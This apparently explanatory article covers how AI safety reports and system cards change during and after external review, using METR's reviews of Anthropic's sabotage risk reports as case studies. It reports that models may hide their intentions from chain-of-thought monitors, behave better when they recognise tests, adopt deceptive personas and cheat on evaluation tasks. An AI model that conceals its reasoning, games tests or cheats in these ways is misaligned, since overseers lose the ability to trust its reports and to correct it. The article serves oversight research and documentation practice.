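# Recording changes to AI system cards and safety reports after external review

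## What is reviewed, and when it can change

Companies that develop large AI models publish documents about the safety of those models. Increasingly, they also report that outsiders tested the model before release or read the document and judged its argument. This helps a reader only if the outsiders examined the same version that the reader now has. Often that version differs slightly, because developers rewrite drafts, continue training models, remove confidential passages and correct errors, sometimes while the outsiders are still at work and sometimes long afterwards.

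### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe the model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision to release it. It grew out of the model card, a short document that researchers proposed in 2018 to explain what a machine-learning model is for and how to use it responsibly. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of covering the whole system to researchers at Meta, who argued that risk arises from the data, model and product together. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as publishers of system cards, and Microsoft and Google as publishers of similar material under other names. There is no common standard for the contents or format. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 ran to forty pages and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.7 to more than two hundred, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham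 and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how developers disclose changes to their models.

In a risk report, a developer argues, with evidence, how large a given risk from its models is. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes the genre most fully. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, so the reports are not tied to individual releases as system cards are. Each report covers all the models available to the public on a set date and some available only to staff. The company's own experts draft it, setting out how a catastrophe might happen, what the models can do, which protections are in place and how much risk remains. The chief executive and a designated safety officer then approve it. GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports also let the company signal that it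 finds the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even when it decides to proceed.

System cards and safety reports rely on each other. The summary of the system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) cites Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which raised the estimated risk from unintended model behaviour from "very low" to "low". The summary gives the new model the same rating. A later revision of that risk report could therefore make the card out of date.

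### Testing a model and reviewing a document

"External review" covers two activities that produce different kinds of knowledge.

People who test a model run it and report findings about its behaviour, such as a success rate or an attack that got through. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that since GPT-4 it has given outside laboratories access to early checkpoints, which are saved states of a model from before its release. For GPT-5, outside teams tested, among other things, how long the model could work on its own, whether it deceived its overseers and how well it could attack computer systems. Some teams had versions with the safety measures removed, and some could read the model's reasoning traces.

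Readers cannot tell from a model's name alone exactly what the testers evaluated. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "configuration" to mean the exact system and conditions of a test, including the tools the model could use, its safeguards and how much computation it could use. These details can matter a great deal. OpenAI cites a cyber test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%.

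Reviewers read the document, usually with supporting evidence that the public does not get, and judge whether its conclusion follows. Under Anthropic's policy, they assess whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and what would reduce the risk further. Their answers can be mixed. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, accepted the conclusion of one Anthropic report but found the evidence in it inadequate (METR, 2026). METR could not have reached that verdict by running the model, because the verdict concerns the report's argument.

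In practice the activities overlap. OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to examine its methods and results when repeating the experiments would take equipment that few organisations outside the large laboratories have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) formed part of a wider assessment, for which Anthropic also shared a large amount of internal data. It is still useful to identify what a given review examined, because the two kinds go out of date for different reasons. A test result goes out of date when the model or its configuration changes, even if the system card does not, while a judgement about an argument goes out of date when the text or the evidence changes, which can happen without any change to the model.

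### Three periods of change

Changes can come while the review is under way, between the end of the review and publication, and after publication.

During a review, the developer answers some of the reviewers' questions by rewriting the report. METR recorded that Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report and METR's own review of it both went through several revisions during that process. The model can also change during a review. In material for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI explained that more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) worked on GPT-4o over several months, using snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. A red teamer testing an earlier snapshot may report a fault that later training removes, and cannot find one that later training introduces.

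Developers usually keep working after the reviewers finish. Staff act on the last recommendations, lawyers remove confidential passages, and the model may go through a final round of training. Reviewers sometimes have to describe the public version before it exists. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) expected the published report to resemble the last draft it had received "in content, though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised to publish an updated review if further changes materially affected its opinions. Outsiders are least likely to notice changes from this period, because they have usually never had the reviewed draft to compare with the published report.

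After publication, the developer can correct or extend the document, or change the model it describes. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves and that the provider does not disclose. The change may be to the model itself or to the parts around it, such as its standing instructions or the filters that screen its answers. They examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Eight kept public release notes, mostly about new models and prices, and only two used them to flag changes relevant to safety. The Chinese developer DeepSeek served a succession of models under the single name "deepseek-chat", with ten documented releases in nineteen months.

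Abraham and Bucknall's most telling finding for claims of external testing is about whether the model on sale is the one that was tested. Only Anthropic's safety evaluation named a fixed snapshot that outsiders could access, and none of the nine companies offered a way to verify that customers reach the model described in the published evaluation. One person did the scoring, though a co-author audited the evidence. Because Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary access, their counts measure what companies disclose, and how often the models changed remains unknown.

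The periods do not always occur in sequence. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was already public when METR published its review of one section in November. When a report comes out before its review, there is no gap between review and publication, and any revision to the public text that the reviewers prompt is made after publication.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer called Northfield sends a draft risk report to an outside institute on 3 March. In the draft, Northfield argues that the risk of its model sabotaging the company's software is very low, because an automated monitor checks everything the model does inside the company. The institute examines the argument and agrees. Before publication, an engineer discovers that the monitor does not cover one team's tools, and Northfield changes "everything the model does" to "most of what the model does". Northfield publishes the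 report on 20 March with the sentence "This report was externally reviewed" on the first page.

The sentence on the first page is true of the 3 March draft, but it is true of the published version only in the loose sense that an outside institute reviewed a report with this title. Most people will take it to mean that the institute accepted the published argument, which the institute never saw. The institute might have accepted the new wording too, or it might have asked what the unwatched team does with the model, but nobody outside Northfield can know that there was anything to ask.

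The edit made the report more accurate, but the sentence that Northfield left unchanged is misleading. Northfield could have corrected it by writing, "The institute reviewed the draft of 3 March; we have since changed the description of the monitor."

### Words for versions and changes

That longer sentence identifies the reviewed version, meaning the exact text or model that the reviewers examined. It would be more useful if Northfield also kept the draft as a frozen version, one that stays unchanged and retrievable, so that anyone with access could compare it with the published report. Software developers also use hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file) and attestations (signed statements about who checked what) for the same purpose.

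A changelog is a dated list of the changes made to a document, ideally with reasons. A redline is a copy that marks every insertion and deletion between two versions but gives no reasons for them. Anthropic (2026) uses both on the page that lists the successive versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For version 3.1, of April 2026, the company explained two clarifications, said that neither significantly changed the substance, and added that there were "smaller edits for style and clarity elsewhere". It did not list these smaller edits in the note, so anyone who wants to check that they are matters of style has to open the redline next to it. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, and for that one Anthropic linked to its reasons but offered no redline on the page, which is defensible when almost every line would be marked.

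Some records are much less detailed. The "safety card" template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) has fields for a version number, a release date and the date of the last update. Readers can tell from a date alone that something changed, but not what.

Redaction is the removal of text from the public version, and it is good practice to mark where text was removed. In its policy, Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in a risk report and to aim to justify it briefly. The grounds it accepts include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy. A redaction may leave every argument unchanged, but it gives reviewers and the public different texts. Reviews can be redacted too. For the review of November 2026, Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's own post, and METR had the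 right to disclose whether this had happened and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. A METR analysis of the pace of AI development inside Anthropic, released the same day, was also redacted. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "we redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

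The hardest term to define is "material change", which here means a change that could alter a reader's or reviewer's conclusion. Such a change can be as short as the few words Northfield replaced, while a developer can add ten pages of background without affecting anyone's view of the risk. Abraham and Bucknall complain that rules for AI often depend on "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them clearly, and they propose measurable triggers for deployed models instead. A large enough shift in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation, a drift in the answers to a large set of prompts would require new documentation, and any change to a component such as a filter would require a logged notice. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and they concede that a company could keep its model steady on the test prompts while its behaviour drifts elsewhere.

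Documents have no obvious equivalent of such a measurement, so somebody has to read both versions and judge how significant the edit is. The developer is an awkward choice because it made the edit and has an interest in calling it minor. The reviewers know best which passages their conclusion rested on, but they can judge the edit only if they receive the new version.

### Why review and revision pull against each other

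Developers should keep editing after a review begins, because changing the text is a large part of what a review is for. Anthropic's policy provides for feedback on a draft to improve the report, and OpenAI presents the changes that outside assessors prompted in one of its experiments as a sign that the process worked. A developer that froze its draft during review could accurately claim that the report had been reviewed, but would publish a worse report with known mistakes in it.

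But every improvement makes the text differ more from the version the reviewers judged. Their criticisms may refer to passages that no longer exist, and their approval may apply to an argument the developer has since replaced. The passages written in response to criticism are also likely to be the least examined, because they are the newest.

Sending each revision back to the reviewers closes this gap, but it takes their time, delays publication, and may well lead to another round of changes. The more the reviewers help shape an argument over repeated rounds, the less their agreement with the final text counts as an outside opinion. In 2026, METR instead wrote separate reviews of an original report and its expected revision, and recommended the review of the original to readers.

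## A review of a draft that kept changing: Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a risk report about Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began, and asked METR to review it. This was practice for similar reports that Anthropic's policy would require for more dangerous models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that they knew of no other developer that had published such a report. Both the report and the review changed over more than two months, and Anthropic and METR published only the last version of each.

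Sabotage risk is the danger that a model, acting on its own and against its developer's intentions, helps to bring about a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) judged this risk very low but not negligible for Opus 4. It argued that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. Anthropic applied these three general claims to nine ways in which sabotage might begin, such as tampering with safety research or copying the model to an outside server. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the conclusion but objected to parts of the reasoning, mostly about the second and third claims.

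### From the August draft to the October report

The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft with its proposed redactions and replacement wording. A few METR staff had already had some influence on the text through informal comments on earlier drafts. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. Soon afterwards Anthropic also shared a draft of a parallel review by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and allowed METR to talk to Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early checkpoint of the model.

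METR then asked for more detail on five subjects:

- how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its automated monitors
- a "deceptive AI" persona that early snapshots of the model sometimes adopted, probably because they had trained on published transcripts from research into AI deception
- how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
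- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on

METR could test some of Anthropic's answers better than others. It considered running Anthropic's monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea after talking to Anthropic's researchers, because the monitors were built to detect different behaviour. On computation, Anthropic first sent a little information about its method and later explained its estimates more fully, but METR could not directly verify them. On whistleblowing, METR had Anthropic's statement that nobody had reported a breach of company policy related to sabotage.

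METR received its last version of the report on 26 October, the day Anthropic says it finalised the text, and dated its review 28 October. So METR judged the report at or very near its final wording, a chance the institute in the Northfield example never had.

Anthropic read METR's review before publication because the two organisations had a mutual nondisclosure agreement. METR's informal understanding was that this step was meant to prevent leaks of confidential information, not to seek Anthropic's approval of its conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic made no modifications, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the process, or make any other changes "we considered problematic". This wording does not rule out small changes that METR thought harmless.

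### The assurance checklist and the interview

METR's assessment depended on facts about the model's training that it could not observe, so near the start it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the developer to confirm or not, with a brief explanation for each. METR had used a similar list with OpenAI when it evaluated GPT-5.

Several of the assumptions concern hidden abilities. METR wanted to know, for example, that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would suppress a dangerous skill. It also wanted to know that no tools or techniques unknown to METR made the model much stronger. Another assumption is that nobody had seen the model deliberately perform badly in a test at any point in training. Others concern the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers. METR asked, among other things, whether training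 had directly penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or scheming.

METR published the assumptions it had asked Anthropic about, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers or even reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed, so readers have to take the answers on trust.

To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees see them, since someone might notice an error. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen them, to find out whether they would describe things the same way. Anthropic called for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact these and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies between that person's beliefs and the checklist.

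One interview is weak support for a questionnaire covering training, testing and access. Even a dozen interviews might have missed some errors. An interview can expose a false answer when the employee knows the right one, but it helps little when the employee shares the company's mistake. The one wrong answer METR describes involved miscommunication inside Anthropic.

### The correction about training pressure

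Developers read a model's chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and use automated monitors to do the same on a larger scale. Both methods depend on the model writing its intentions down. Suppose that during training a model writes "I will fake this result", and the scoring system gives it a lower reward for that sentence. The model may learn to stop faking results, or it may learn to fake them without writing the sentence, in which case the monitor would find nothing wrong in its reasoning. METR was asking about this kind of training pressure.

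In its first answers to the checklist, Anthropic indicated that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. METR says Anthropic revised "certain sections" of the report as a result, but does not identify them.

One of them is almost certainly the defence of the second claim. Anthropic now acknowledges there that its training "did apply some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged Opus 4 and its predecessor from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. It adds that "internal miscommunications" about this became clear only in response to METR's questions. By then it had moved away from the practice in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and it says its work with METR sped up some of the changes.

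This change was material because the second claim depends partly on the model's reasoning being informative. Anthropic argued that a deceptive model would have to devise a way to hide its motives without reasoning about it in writing, and thought this very unlikely. METR replied that the model might leave such thoughts unwritten naturally or because training had taught it to, and that the pressure Anthropic had now acknowledged made this more plausible. METR classed the objection as a "significant issue", its term for a disagreement that creates real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion. The published review has three such issues. Another is that Opus 4 might recognise a test without reasoning about it and behave better as a result, an objection that stems partly from the same worry.

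METR was only slightly less confident and still agreed that the risk was low, citing the limited abilities of Opus 4 and experience with earlier models.

The size of the correction is much harder to establish. Anthropic changed its description of the pressure from "negligible" to "some", and METR elsewhere describes it as pressure "to a limited extent". Neither gives a figure, such as the share of training in which the problem occurred. It is also unclear what the August draft said about this. "Negligible" comes from the confidential checklist, and the draft might have repeated the word, made the point more vaguely or left it out.

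### How METR judged the redactions

Anthropic's redactions are the one kind of change for which the public has a fairly complete account. METR had the full text and the shortened one side by side, and Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four criteria:

1. **Scope:** what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave in public.
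3. **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in openness.
4. **Materiality:** whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR found the redactions fairly small. They covered technical details of how Anthropic filters training data, trains its models and changes them between generations, and the state of some internal research. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse or protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fit one of these reasons. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred.

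METR considered one group of redactions material to its assessment. Anthropic had withheld from the public report its estimate of how much more "effective compute" went into Opus 4 than into the previous model. (Effective compute is a measure of scale that counts better algorithms as extra computation.) It had also redacted details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. These facts helped METR judge how capable Opus 4 was likely to be and whether the report's conclusion extended to Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to keep them private, but recommended summarising what was missing. Anthropic did so, and the published report now mentions that the private version contained a coarse estimate of the scale-up.

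Neither organisation published anything like this for the revisions to the argument. In the discussion of one route to sabotage, Anthropic tells readers that it redacted "one additional weak mitigating factor", a fairly small matter, but it never lists the sections it rewrote after finding that it had misdescribed the model's training.

### What a reader can recover of the earlier draft

A footnote gives the best measure of how much changed. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appear.

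An issue could also leave the list without a change to the text, since Anthropic might have satisfied METR with private evidence, or METR might have changed its mind. METR confirms that the published report addresses many of the issues it had flagged, and that Anthropic also dealt with points raised in conversation or in other messages, but it does not list the issues that disappeared. The footnote is reassuring in one respect, because it mentions no "critical" disagreements in the earlier version. METR reserved that third category for disagreements likely to affect the main conclusion.

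Anthropic's own account, on the first page of the report, is more general. It says it finished the main draft on 20 August and then made "some further edits" in response to the reviews. It describes these edits as clarifications of the existing situation, not new safeguards. Apart from the passage on training pressure, it does not discuss the edits individually, and the report has no changelog.

The announcement suggests larger changes. Bowman and colleagues wrote that drafting the report and working with the reviewers had led them to "substantially revise our threat models", meaning their picture of how sabotage might happen. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, Bowman (2025) recalled that the team had to keep refining its list of nine pathways. The two accounts are compatible if most of that work came before 20 August, but Anthropic does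 not say when it happened, so readers cannot tell whether METR began with the same nine pathways it finally reviewed.

Anthropic published the internal review, by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, at the same time. According to Bowman's summary, the internal team checked the facts, analysed many of the results itself, disputed some of the framing and agreed with the conclusion. The review is useful as a second opinion, but it doesn't show which passages Anthropic changed because of the internal team and which because of METR.

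Readers can find a few more traces of the changes by comparing the published documents. One of Anthropic's footnotes mentions warning signs from Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that arose during the later stages of the external review, so that footnote cannot have been in the August draft. In its recommendations, METR writes that it "originally proposed" that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on the model's reasoning, and then welcomes the steps Anthropic has suggested. One quotation also differs between the documents, though the difference is harmless and a reader would notice it only by accident. METR quotes Anthropic as describing sabotage that "[sets] up the conditions" for a later catastrophe, while the published report has "create the conditions". Either METR was quoting an older draft or Anthropic changed the sentence afterwards.

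METR's web page announcing the review reproduces only the executive summary, which mentions that the report and the review went through several revisions. The account of the training-pressure correction is in an appendix to the full document, where most readers will not look.

### Whether the drafts should have stayed private

There is a good case for keeping this sort of exchange confidential. Anthropic was more likely to share unfinished work and sensitive details if METR would not publish them, and METR could raise a doubtful objection and withdraw it without embarrassing anyone. The exchange also uncovered a mistake about training, improved the report and sped up changes to how Anthropic trains its models. Some disagreements still became public, since METR published its 12 remaining issues. Bowman and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse all of the reviewers' concerns and had preferred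 to release the report without waiting for consensus.

The drawback is that readers mainly see the argument after it has been corrected, so it is hard to judge how reliable Anthropic's unchecked statements are. METR asked for more detail on five subjects, and on one of them Anthropic discovered that its first answer was wrong. One in five is not an estimate of the error rate in the whole report, because METR chose subjects it thought important or doubtful, but it is relevant to anyone deciding how far to trust the many statements METR had no time to pursue. A list of the issues that METR raised and Anthropic resolved would help such readers much more.

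Recording even one correction later proved useful to outside researchers. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety research group Redwood Research discusses the Opus 4 episode alongside two technical errors in later models ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). One error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The other was a much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6. Redwood attributes the Opus 4 case to unclear priorities more than to a bug, and grants that Anthropic's risk assessments did not rely heavily on the chain of thought, but still sees a pattern of inadequate processes. It could include Opus 4 in that pattern because Anthropic had admitted the miscommunication in print instead of quietly correcting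 the passage.

Confidentiality is a strong reason to withhold complete drafts and private messages, but a weaker reason to withhold a list of changes. METR could have described each of the six significant issues in a line or two, stating the objection and whether Anthropic had rewritten the passage, supplied evidence or persuaded the reviewers. Anthropic would have needed to check the list for secrets, as it did with the review itself, and some entries might have been vague. Some journals go further and publish the referees' reports alongside the finished paper.

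## Two reviews for two versions: METR and Anthropic in 2026

METR's next two reviews of Anthropic's work, unlike its review of the 2025 pilot, listed the objections METR withdrew because Anthropic had corrected its text or was expected to. Both reviews concerned Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In each case METR published its original review of the uncorrected report together with an updated review that allowed for the corrections. No corrected version of either report can be found.

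| | Sabotage risk report | Section on automated R&D |
|---|---|---|
| Review began | 11 February | 6 March |
| METR sent its criticisms | 25 February | 25 March and 14 April |
| Anthropic sent a revised text | 3 March | Never; METR anticipated the changes |
| METR submitted both reviews for clearance | 4 March | 27 April |
| METR published both reviews | 12 March | 8 May |
| Significant issues (original, updated) | 8, 6 | 5, 4 |
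| Minor issues (original, updated) | 15, 9 | 4, 3 |

### A report that was already public

Anthropic announced its *Sabotage Risk Report* in its policy log on 10 February, the day before METR's review began. METR apparently received the text Anthropic had just published, with five redacted passages restored, though METR calls it a draft with proposed redactions. Anthropic had promised in the report to show the redacted passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

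Unlike in 2025, readers can compare most of the reviewed text with the criticisms. The sentences METR quotes from the opening argument match the public copy word for word, but one of its summaries differs. Anthropic claims in its public list that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", whereas METR writes only "misaligned goals". METR may have shortened the claim, taken it from another passage or worked from slightly different text. The difference matters a little, because a model that can hide a bad habit may still be unable to hide a lasting and dangerous aim, and because this is the only claim on which METR recorded its agreement as "uncertain".

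The argument resembled the one in the pilot. Anthropic claimed that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, that the model could not have hidden them from those tests, and that the model was too limited to do much harm unnoticed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents, so its agreement rests partly on events after Anthropic wrote the report.

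METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers changed METR's assessment before Anthropic revised anything. For example, Anthropic had used an earlier model to check whether any of its training tasks rewarded the pursuit of power. It said publicly that the check had failed to run on "a small minority" of tasks. It told METR privately that the figure was 4%, and that staff had looked at the unchecked tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR then reduced its objection from significant to minor and published the figure.

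### The objections that METR withdrew

On 3 March Anthropic sent METR a revised report. In its updated review, METR dropped 2 significant issues, 6 minor ones and 1 that it had already marked as resolved through private correspondence.

One significant issue was where dangerous goals could come from. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. It argued that its tasks were too narrow to reward power-seeking directly, and that the main remaining danger was a model learning to cheat for rewards and then misbehaving more widely. METR objected that dangerous goals could also come from pretraining, when the model learns from a huge amount of text, or from supervised fine-tuning, when it learns from example answers.

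After reading the revised report, METR withdrew this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on Anthropic's claim about training. Its ratings of the other 14 claims did not change. METR does not describe the new passage, so readers can't tell from its list of withdrawn issues how Anthropic resolved the objection. Anthropic may have added an argument about the other stages of training, which would give readers more reason to believe the claim, or narrowed the claim so that the objection no longer applied.

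The issue already resolved by correspondence concerned Subversion Strategy, a test of whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers never notice but users eventually would. Anthropic had left out the results, writing that it had not managed to bring out the model's full ability on the test and had no confidence in them. METR thought Anthropic should report them anyway. Anthropic told METR privately that the model had performed poorly, and METR marked the issue as resolved, though the public report still lacked the result. Anthropic then added information to the 3 March version, and METR deleted the entry. Without that version, the public can learn the result only from METR.

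The other significant issue METR dropped was a request to specify which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably in testable statements. Several of the minor ones concerned reasoning Anthropic had not spelled out, such as its reasons for asserting that poisoned training data would "struggle to compete" with ordinary data.

Anthropic could address most of these objections by revising the text, but the rest mostly called for new experiments. METR suspected that Opus 4.6 could recognise artificial tests, and wanted Anthropic to measure how often it did so and whether it then behaved differently. METR also wanted direct measurements of the model's ability to reason without revealing its thoughts. It doubted Anthropic's tests partly because of misbehaviour found outside the company. METR had counted 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5,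 although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

Anthropic did not make one change METR had requested, which would have taken only a sentence. Anthropic had listed the conditions under which its assessment would also apply to future models, and METR wanted it to add that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale with greater opportunities for sabotage. Anthropic had included this condition in its 2025 report. METR repeated the request in the updated review without explaining why Anthropic had not met it.

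Anthropic's revision also seems to have left in an error that the company had admitted. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks during ordinary work without attracting attention. It later told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments. METR kept the issue and the same quotation from the report in its updated review, which suggests that Anthropic had not corrected the passage.

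### Changes that METR did not list

METR quotes every issue it removed, but says only that it "updated the text" of a small number of the issues it kept. Both reviews are public, so readers can find these edits by comparing them. In the original review, METR considered the differences in scale and training between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 large enough that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one. In the updated review, METR calls them only "plausibly" large enough and no longer asks for experimental evidence on the point. It does not explain either change.

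The reviews also happen to show what was probably a small correction by Anthropic. METR quotes a sentence about sabotage from the February report with a grammatical error, marked "[sic]", and quotes it from the March version without the error. Readers cannot check the rest of the report for small changes this way, because they have only the sentences METR chose to quote.

METR received the revised report on 3 March and submitted its updated review the next day. That is enough time to check whether new passages answer known objections, but it leaves little time to look for new problems in a report of about fifty pages. METR doesn't say whether it reread the whole report or concentrated on the changes. It describes its updates as "mostly subtractive", and the appendix lists no new issues.

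### A missing answer counted as a "no"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the company's new policy and covered four kinds of catastrophic risk. METR reviewed the short section on automated research and development (R&D). That section concerns the risk that AI systems able to do research without people could speed up science and technology enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or cause catastrophes themselves if they had dangerous goals.

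Anthropic judged this risk very low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer measure the limits of its ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people chose "unlikely", defined in the survey as a chance below 50%. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then sent those five direct messages and reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind, or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote in the Risk Report, "None of the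 participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

During the review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". If so, Anthropic had no answer from that person to its question and had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR classed this as a significant issue in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and suggested reporting that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, had put the chance below 50%.

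The error was small, one answer in sixteen, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence, and the missing answer was from someone whose first response had pointed to a higher risk. METR saw summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees, but not the messages themselves, and found no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

The same mistake appears in other documents. In the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that "0 of 16 participants" thought the model could become such a replacement. In March, METR criticised that sentence for overstating the result by leaving out the initial answers. But METR itself wrote at the time that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones, which is inconsistent with what it learned later. A 17 July copy of METR's page introducing the March reviews had no correction.

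The other issue METR expected Anthropic to fix was minor. The survey asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but the Risk Report left out that word. The omission makes it seem that the employees ruled out replacement even after large improvements.

Neither correction would have made the survey strong evidence. "Unlikely" was the lowest answer available, so an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at almost zero would have given the same answer. METR also doubted that people could accurately estimate AI's effect on their work, because its own experiments with software developers had shown how hard this is. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose the direction, so ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. METR accepted the conclusion only with outside evidence, including its own tests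 and months of public use.

### Anthropic's power over the reviews

As in 2025, Anthropic checked the reviews before publication under a nondisclosure agreement. It could also veto publication. METR says this is because the process is still a pilot, and that it wants to limit future checks to redactions.

Anthropic did not use the veto in either case. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. METR says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing detail. In May, Anthropic required no redactions, although METR had judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic evidently tolerated serious criticism, but readers cannot tell whether METR would have written more harshly without the veto.

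Anthropic did give METR one useful protection by allowing it to say publicly at any time that a review was under way. If METR had done so and no review had been published, people would have known to ask what had happened. METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but it does not say whether it could have disclosed a veto.

Anthropic also decided what to leave out of its own reports. METR considered the five redactions in the sabotage report reasonable, though it thought Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside. It accepted the label "intellectual property protection" for four, but noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. For the fifth, which Anthropic had withheld for public safety, METR would have preferred a label that also mentioned operational security. METR did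 not judge whether Anthropic should have published the further information it gave in private correspondence. The R&D section had no marked redactions for METR to assess, but it relied heavily on internal evidence that the public could not see.

### Whether Anthropic updated the reports

When METR published the March reviews, it expected Anthropic to update the public sabotage report, and in May it expected an update to the Risk Report as well. No updated version of either report can be found. The available copies date from 11 February for the sabotage report and 26 February for the Risk Report, and neither contains a changelog. A 1 July copy of Anthropic's policy log has no entry for a revision of either report. On 17 July, more than four months after the March reviews came out, METR's page about the sabotage report still described the update as expected.

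Anthropic could still have revised a report without mentioning it in the log, which mainly records changes to the policy itself. A revised report may also have a new web address. When Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, the corrected file appeared at a different address, so someone who kept checking the old address would have missed it. Unlike the original, the corrected file has a changelog, dated 10 April, three days after the date on the cover.

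Still, the Mythos example makes it harder to explain why Anthropic did not correct the February reports. Anthropic evidently could correct a risk report quickly and list the changes, even added page numbers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 itself lists a correction of a tenth of a percentage point to a test score. Anthropic may have decided that its next risk report, published in August, made corrections to the February one unnecessary, but anyone who opens the available copy of the February report will still read that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

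Anthropic would also have needed to make any corrections to the sabotage argument in two places, because it had reused much of the argument in the February Risk Report, some of it word for word. But on its March page, METR mentions an expected update only to the separate sabotage report.

### Reviewing text that does not yet exist

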